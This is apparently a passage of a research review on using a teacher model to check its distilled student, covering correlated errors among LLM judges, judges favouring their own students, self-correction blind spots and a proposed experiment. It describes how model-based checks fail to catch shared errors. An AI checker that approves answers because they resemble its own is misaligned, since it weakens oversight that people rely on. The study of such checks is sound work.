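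Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers corrected for each model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and it tended to be weaker for the larger judges. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, which got 41% of the questions right in multiple-choice form. It accepted 67% of the answers of Llama-3.1-70B, which got 51% right. If those accuracies also held for free text, Qwen2.5-72B accepted at least half of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least a third of Llama's. Free-text accuracy is usually lower, which would raise both minimums.

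The researchers also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard, pairing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more alike their errors were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, replacing a teacher with another company's model will add less and less independence to the check.

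*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend in a larger collection of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although the companies had announced no connection between the models.

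The 60% covers only questions both models get wrong, so it is not a false acceptance rate. If a checker that re-solves the problem is wrong on half of the questions the author gets wrong, it repeats 30% of the author's errors and catches the other 70%. Kim and colleagues simulated this kind of checker by comparing models' answers, without asking any model for a verdict. Their checkers overrated less accurate models, particularly those from the checker's own company. The checkers underrated more accurate models, because a checker that can't solve a question marks every right answer to it wrong.

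Both studies treat all wrong options as equally tempting, so two unrelated models that fall for the same trap look related. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, corrected for this using the answers of other models. For 18 models from six families, they first estimated how often each model fails on questions of a given difficulty. Their index for a pair of models is the average over all questions of

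*a* × (*Y*₁*Y*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂),

where *Y*₁*Y*₂ is 1 if both models fail and 0 otherwise, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their expected failure rates, and *a* is the share of other models that get the question right. If two models would each fail an easy question 10% of the time, they should fail it together 1% of the time, and any excess suggests a shared blind spot. A second index measures whether they choose the same wrong option more often than its general appeal would predict.

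Both indices predicted which models a judge would overrate, with correlations of about 0.5 on exam questions and 0.45 on mathematics problems, while most simpler measures of overlap did not. But the mathematics result was significant only when the index weighted questions by *a* itself, and it disappeared when Kuai and colleagues dropped the weight or squared it. The indices also did not help much in choosing among judges. A majority vote of three judges was 84.7% accurate, weighting the judges by their accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and adding a penalty for shared errors raised it only to 88.2%.

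### Checkers from other families

If similar models share errors, a model from another company should be better at catching the student's mistakes. The results of Lu and colleagues support this, as does the small overlap between the self-consistent errors of Qwen and Llama. But a model's family is an unreliable guide to how independent it is as a checker.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared models that judged factual claims using the same evidence. Error consistency was 0.78 between a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and a Gemma model, but only 0.52 between two Qwen models of different sizes. Models of similar ability may be misled by the same evidence, whoever built them. The study also tested systems in which some models proposed a verdict and another audited it. When a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model audited proposals from the 27-billion-parameter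 one, the errors in the final verdicts were more consistent with those of the auditor's model (0.62) than with those of the proposers' model (0.34), so the choice of the last checker matters.

Adding more judges runs into a limit. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation ρ, then *k* judges provide about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. However many judges one adds, the number of independent ones can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 4.8 in the first panel and 2.6 in the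 second.

These correlations reduce the benefit of a second checker without removing it. Suppose a teacher catches 30% of copied errors and a model from another family catches 60%. If their misses were independent, the two together would catch 72%. With a correlation of 0.21 they would catch 67%, and with 0.39 they would catch 63%. Each total is more than twice what the teacher catches alone, but most of the improvement comes from the outside model, and the two together would also reject more correct answers.

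The outside model also has to be good at checking. In Song's code-review experiment, where models looked for errors planted in programs and documents, reviews by the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than a fresh review by the model that wrote the work. The scores in *Hard2Verify* imply that Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps in olympiad solutions by GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, but caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. Although Llama belongs to a different family from all three, it was almost useless as a safeguard on problems this hard.

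A better way to choose a checker is to measure how many of the student's errors it shares. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and identify the mistakes that judges share. For a distilled student, the set should include errors copied from the teacher, because a model from another family may easily catch the student's new errors but have learned some of the same falsehoods from the same public text.

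### How much of the catch rate survives

Some evidence supports the most pessimistic view, that the teacher's approval becomes worthless as the student improves. Jin and colleagues fed a model's verdicts back to it over five rounds of correction. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, and the model corrected at most 6%. The trend Goel and colleagues found suggests that outside checkers will also become less independent as models improve.

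But a checker won't necessarily accept an error that it shares with the author. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested how a model responds to wrong answers that it didn't write, and found that the response depended on how plausible they were. The model changed 75% of the wrong answers that were hard to tell from the right one, 93% of the easier ones and 99% of those unrelated to the question. It had answered most of these questions correctly itself, so the figures mostly apply to errors that it hadn't made. Still, they suggest that a checker gradually becomes less likely to reject a wrong answer as the answer becomes more plausible to it. The teacher should therefore be more likely to reject an error that it makes in a fifth of its samples than one it makes every time.

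A check by the same model can also use information that the author didn't have. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several sources of this advantage. Several attempts at a task may disagree, which shows the checker where to look. The checker can also concentrate on one claim and search for evidence about it. People can supply lists of things to check, including requirements that every attempt overlooked. Only these lists address errors that the model makes every time, since such errors produce no disagreement to investigate.

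Better procedures and training can recover some of the checking accuracy lost when the checker resembles the author. Jin and colleagues built a procedure on their narrow question about the image, in which the model records what it sees before it learns which answer the observation supports. With the same model in every role, the share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that hides the proposed answer, and accuracy averaged over right and wrong answers was higher. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training small models to check their own solutions made them much more accurate at it, and also better at checking other models' solutions. Like the proof verifier that Shao and colleagues trained, these models needed training to become critical of their own work.

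The catch rates on self-consistent errors show roughly how much the remaining gap helps. In the earlier example, the student is wrong 10% of the time and copied 70% of its errors from the teacher, which catches 80% of the new errors and accepts 95% of right answers. Suppose all the copied errors are ones the teacher makes every time. If the teacher compares the student's answers with fresh ones of its own and catches 4% of the copied errors, 7.9% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it judges the answers directly and catches 15%, the figure is 7.1%. Using a probe on the teacher's activations lowers it to 6.5%, and adding a second model's activations lowers it to 5.5%. If the teacher caught copied errors as often as new ones, it would be 2.3%.

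## Experiments with teachers reading their own students

The catch rates in that calculation come from models that judged their own answers. Only a few experiments have had a teacher read its own student's work, and most of the researchers wanted to train a better student, not to measure how reliable the teacher's approval is. Their results are still useful because they compare several ways for a teacher to respond to a student's mistake.

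### Continuing a wrong solution and criticising it

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments. Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B by on-policy distillation, with Qwen3-4B as its teacher. The student then wrote one solution to each of 900 mathematics problems, and the researchers randomly picked 150 correct and 150 incorrect solutions. They cut each solution at seven roughly evenly spaced points. The teacher wrote 16 completions from each cut and 16 from the problem alone.

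When the student's solution was right, at least 93% of the teacher's endings were also right, wherever the solution was cut. For 85 of the 150 wrong solutions, the teacher could usually solve the problem unaided, with an average success rate of 82%. Its success rate fell as it read more of the student's work, reaching 29% at the last cut. Over the same span, the share of endings that gave the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. The teacher hardly ever gave that answer when it started from scratch, so it must have been following the student's text.

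The researchers then gave the teacher the same unfinished solutions, split into numbered paragraphs, and asked it to list the steps that contained errors. The teacher did not have the correct answer, and the prompt did not reveal that the student would end up wrong. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, which had the correct answer, judged 73% to 81% of the listed errors to be real. The share was 73% at points from which the teacher almost always failed to finish the solution correctly and 74% at points from which it mostly succeeded. With an even smaller student, Qwen3-0.6B, the teacher's success rate at finishing wrong solutions fell from 89% to 38%, and 77% to 84% of the errors it listed were real.

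A teacher that follows a mistake when it continues a student's solution can often still point out the mistake when asked. This is the best evidence so far from a real teacher-student pair that a teacher can judge a solution correctly even when it fails to produce a correct one. The result has limitations, though, and doesn't measure how often a teacher would catch its student's mistakes.

The 73 to 81% is the teacher's precision, the share of its complaints that were justified. A teacher that lists one error in each of 40 out of 100 wrong solutions, with 30 of those errors real, has a precision of 75% even though it found nothing wrong with the other 60 solutions. The grading was also generous, because a complaint counted as justified if the step merely repeated an earlier mistake or relied on one. After an early mistake, a teacher could object to almost any later step that depended on it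 and be counted right. Solutions that go further astray have more of these steps, so the steady precision may hide some loss of skill. The test also left out the student's correct solutions, so a teacher that objects to every solution would look no worse for it.

In another experiment, the teacher received the correct answer and was told in the prompt that the student's final answer was wrong. It then listed at least one usable error in 161 of 163 solutions. This result does not show that the teacher could have recognized the wrong answers without being told.

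The test is also limited by its choice of problems. The teacher gave the student's wrong answer in about 1% of its unaided attempts on the 85 problems, or roughly 14 of 1,360. The teacher could therefore make at most about four of the 85 errors a fifth of the time or more. Nearly all the rest are new errors in the sense used here. The other 65 wrong solutions were to problems that the teacher solved in fewer than half of its attempts. Most copied errors would be among these, but the researchers didn't ask the teacher to criticise them in this test. They make up 43% of the sample, which is a large share to leave out when assessing the teacher as a safeguard.

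### Comparing probabilities and asking for a judgement

On-policy distillation already has the teacher compute a probability for every token the student writes. If a large disagreement between the two models indicated a wrong answer, the teacher could check the student with no extra computation. Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *DiffGate*, tested this with a Qwen3-8B teacher and a Qwen3-1.7B student trained only by distillation. They averaged the disagreement over all the tokens of each solution, on a natural-logarithm scale, and measured how well this average separated right solutions from wrong ones.

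| Problems | Disagreement on right solutions | Disagreement on wrong solutions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.150 | 0.148 | 0.50 |
| DeepMath (mathematics) | 0.188 | 0.184 | 0.49 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 0.478 | 0.551 | 0.60 |

The disagreement does not help predict whether a mathematics solution is right, and it helps only a little on code. By the conversion used earlier for self-consistent errors, the AUROC of 0.60 on code means that a check that rejects 5% of the right programs would catch about 10% of the wrong ones. Summing the disagreement over a solution seems to work better than averaging it, but mostly because wrong solutions differ in length from right ones. Within a wrong solution, the largest disagreements often fall on ordinary words rather than on the mistaken step.

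The disagreement measure fails to detect an error that the student has copied from the teacher. If the teacher writes "9 days" in the running problem with probability 0.2 and the student has learned to do the same, the disagreement is log(0.2/0.2), which is zero. The measure is lowest where the student imitates the teacher most closely, whether it has copied a skill or a mistake.

The researchers behind CriticOPD, the training method that came out of the Qwen3-4B experiment, compared the two kinds of check on the same text. At 132 points where a student had gone wrong, they took one 64-token passage that continued the error and another that corrected it. When the teacher scored the passages in the ordinary way, the correction scored only 0.24 per token higher. When the teacher's own written criticism was in the prompt, the gap grew to 1.47. The criticism included the correct answer, so not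 all of the improvement came from the teacher's ability to find errors. But the answer alone doesn't explain why criticism helps in training. Compared with students that received both, students that received only the correct answer were 5.9 points less accurate, while leaving out the answer lowered accuracy by only 0.85 points.

Comparing probabilities and asking for a judgement are therefore different checks, and a developer who has run the first can't assume that the second would agree. Both projects also use an automatic checker, not the teacher, to decide which solutions are wrong. In CriticOPD, the teacher criticises a solution only after the checker has found that its final answer doesn't match the reference. In DiffGate, the teacher's probabilities influence training only on solutions that failed the check. This is sensible for mathematics, where answer keys exist, but a teacher that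 acts as a safeguard has to make that first decision itself.

### A teacher with a wrong solution in hand

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked teachers to make this decision. Its training method has a teacher find the first mistake in a student's solution, so the researchers first tested how well teachers can do this. They had three teachers judge 100 student solutions to mathematics problems, half of them right. Each teacher first solved the problem itself and used its own solution as a reference. In two further runs, the researchers replaced that reference, once with a correct solution and once with a deliberately wrong one. The third teacher in the table is a stronger model, described only as state of the art.

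| Teacher | Own solutions right | Verdicts right, own solution as reference | Verdicts right, correct reference | Verdicts right, wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 88% | 91% | 60% |
| Gemma3-27B | 67% | 86% | 93% | 51% |
| State-of-the-art model | 93% | 91% | 92% | 81% |

Using their own solutions, all three teachers judged 86 to 91% of the students' work correctly, even though two of them had failed about a third of the problems. Han and colleagues conclude that judging is more robust than solving, but the comparison somewhat favors judging, since guessing alone gets half of the verdicts right. If the two weaker teachers judged as well with their own correct solutions as with the ones the researchers supplied, then on the problems they couldn't solve, Qwen3-32B must have given the right verdict about 82% of the time and Gemma3-27B about 72%. Perhaps the student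 usually failed the problems that the teacher failed, so the teacher was usually correct to reject an answer different from its own.

The last column is closer to the case of a copied error, where the teacher believes a wrong solution is right. Gemma3-27B did no better than guessing, and Qwen3-32B did little better. The strongest teacher kept most of its accuracy, presumably because it recognized that the reference was wrong. These results could be too pessimistic, because a solution presented as the reference may have more authority than the teacher's own habits. They could also be too optimistic, because a wrong reference leaves the teacher's knowledge intact, while a teacher that has learned a false rule has no correct knowledge to check it against.

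The sample is also small, at a hundred solutions, so differences of under about ten points between the teachers may be chance. The drop to 51% and 60% is much too large to be chance. Han and colleagues therefore have Cliff use a teacher's judgement during training only on problems where an automatic checker has confirmed the teacher's own solution. This excludes every problem the teacher got wrong, and with them most of the copied errors.

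### Judges that prefer their own students

Real teachers have also compared their students with other models' students, and the clearest result of these comparisons is that teachers favour their own. For *Preference Leakage*, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained one copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three students differed only in their teacher. Two students then answered the 1,305 questions in two standard collections, and the teachers chose the better answer to each.

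The score works as follows. Let *a* be the share of comparisons that a student wins when its own teacher judges, *b* the share it wins when the other student's teacher judges, and *m* the average of the two. The researchers work out by what fraction each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average, then take the mean over both students. With no ties, this simplifies to

score = (*a* − *m*) / (2*m*(1 − *m*)).

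In their worked example, GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, so the score is 0.0915/(2 × 0.4595 × 0.5405), or 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to *a* − *b*, the difference between the two judges' percentages. The table gives averages over the two collections of questions.

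| Teachers that judged each other's students | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. The score measures only how far two judges differ, not which one is unfair, so the researchers had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions. Measured against these human choices, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least. Developers evidently can't correct for a teacher's favouritism by subtracting a fixed amount.

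A judge's bias towards its own student persists through a chain of models. When a student of the judge wrote the training data for a second student, the judge still favoured the second student, with a score of 19.3%. The score was 8.9% when the judge came from the same series as the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging a student of GPT-4o, and 2.8% when the judge was an older relative. The score grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data and was highest for the smallest students. The bias was stronger on subjective questions, such as writing tasks, than on mathematics.

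Much of the effect seems to come from style. None of the judges could identify its own students' answers much better than chance, yet a small classifier trained on the answers identified the right teacher out of three 82.4% of the time. Leaving out the author's name is therefore not enough to remove the bias. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, one pair's score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, while another's fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. Telling a judge to be impartial did not reduce the bias, but adjusting its scores with a set of human-judged comparisons cut a separate measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

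A teacher can favour a student without being worse at catching its errors, because a comparison forces the teacher to choose even if both answers are wrong. If two students both answer 1,620 metres in the running problem, a teacher may prefer the one whose layout resembles its own. That raises the student's win rate, but a neutral judge choosing at random would not have caught the error either. A teacher could also be perfectly fair between students and accept every wrong answer from both. High scores on this measure are therefore more a warning about leaderboards and choosing among students than about verification. Style could still matter for a yes-or-no check if a familiar manner makes the teacher more likely to accept doubtful answers. That would lower the catch rate on new errors as well as copied ones, but *Preference Leakage* did not test it.

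### The same error in someone else's text

A teacher does have one advantage over a model that checks itself, because the student's answer reaches it as someone else's text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured how much this is worth. He took questions with a wrong answer or a faulty solution and presented each in two ways. In one, the error stood in the user's message. In the other, it stood in the model's own unfinished reply, as though the model had just written it. The words were identical, and the model passed if it went on to reach the right answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

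1 − (success with the error in its own reply) / (success with the error in the user's message).

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering. The table shows average success rates on the three sets of questions.

| Questions | Error in the model's own reply | The same, with "Wait" added | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 50% | 96% | 91% |
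| School word problems with a planted mistake | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Mathematics problems with mistakes that models really made | 20% | 50% | 62% |

On the word problems, the blind spot is 1 − 0.18/0.88, or about 79%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could correct these errors but were not doing so. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, since the usual example conversations almost never show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Training one model on 5,306 examples of such corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Models that reason at length, which learn from text where the writer often reconsiders, have little or no blind spot.

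This probably explains part of the contrast in the CriticOPD experiment. When the teacher continued a student's solution, the student's text was in the teacher's own reply, but when it criticised the solution, the text was in the user's message. The Qwen3-4B teacher worked without extended reasoning, and Tsui found the largest blind spots in models of that kind. Token scoring in on-policy distillation has the same weakness, because the teacher rates the student's words as a continuation of its own. A judging prompt avoids the problem, and adding "Wait" would do little for a teacher that already reads the answer as someone else's.

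Most of the errors in Tsui's main test, however, came from models other than the one being tested. GPT-4.1 had planted the errors in the word problems, and other models had made the real ones. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made in mathematics and in factual answers, and showed each model its own errors as if a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8% of cases, or 10 to 13% for mathematical reasoning when he left out the hardest problems. By comparison, when correcting other writers' errors on school problems, Llama-3.1-8B had succeeded 65% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 90%.

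These two results show that moving the text out of the teacher's own reply removes its habit of continuing past a mistake. The move doesn't supply a fact the teacher never learned or correct a rule it learned wrongly, and a student copies those gaps and wrong rules. The 4.3 to 10.8% is a low estimate of the catch rate, because it leaves out cases in which a model objected to the answer without finding the right one. If a teacher caught only 10% of copied errors in the example used throughout, in which 70% of the student's errors are copies, 7.5% of the answers it accepted would be wrong, compared with 10% before the check.

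### The experiment that is still missing

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have directly measured how often a teacher catches errors that its student copied from it. Of the studies above, CriticOPD used a real teacher and student but tested criticism on problems the teacher could solve. Cliff asked for verdicts but did not separate copied errors from others. Tsui used models' own errors but no students, and the judges in *Preference Leakage* compared answers but did not have to reject any.

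The experiment that needs the least new work would apply the audit described earlier to the CriticOPD data. The researchers already had the student's right and wrong solutions, and 16 independent attempts by the teacher at each problem they studied, so only the verdicts are missing. Their 900 problems yielded 354 wrong solutions with a final answer. If 43% of these again fall on problems the teacher usually fails, that leaves about 150, enough to estimate a catch rate near 30% to within about seven points. Fewer than 150 would be true copies of the teacher's errors, since the teacher and student may give different wrong answers to the same problem.

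But a low catch rate in such a test could have two causes. The teacher might miss the errors because it shares them, or because the problems are too hard for any checker of its ability. Separating the causes requires two teachers that differ only in the error. Li and colleagues already built most of this setup when they planted errors in teachers to see when students would copy them. Besides the teacher that stops its lists an item early, they trained a clean one from the same model on complete lists, but they never asked either one to judge.

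The missing experiment would mix the short lists that students learned from the faulty teacher with complete ones, and give them all to both teachers in the same prompt. This would hold fixed the answers, their style and difficulty, and the checker's general ability, so any difference in the catch rate would come from sharing the error. Students trained with forward KL ended their lists early in 13 to 23% of samples, so about 1,300 to 2,300 samples would supply 300 copied errors. Li and colleagues also trained teachers with error rates from 2 to 78%. Repeating the test with each of them would show how fast the catch rate falls as the teacher's own error rate rises, and whether judging works better than solving the problem again at every level.

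A missing list item is easy to catch, though, since a teacher only has to count to eight. Training a model to write short lists some of the time may also not change what it treats as a complete list. The wrong number that the team planted in database queries would be a better test, and a false fact would be better still. Davidson and colleagues' method of teaching models invented facts would suit this, with one teacher taught a true version and the other a false version.

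Natural errors need a different control because researchers can't remove them from a teacher to make a clean copy. Agarwal and colleagues used a suitable control for their particle-physics classifiers: they trained every student a second time without a teacher. In a language-model version of the experiment, the teacher would judge both versions of the student on questions that both get wrong. If it catches fewer of the distilled version's errors, the difference is due to distillation and not to the difficulty of the questions. Researchers would first have to reword both sets of answers in a common style, because the teacher's bias toward its own student's style could produce the same result.
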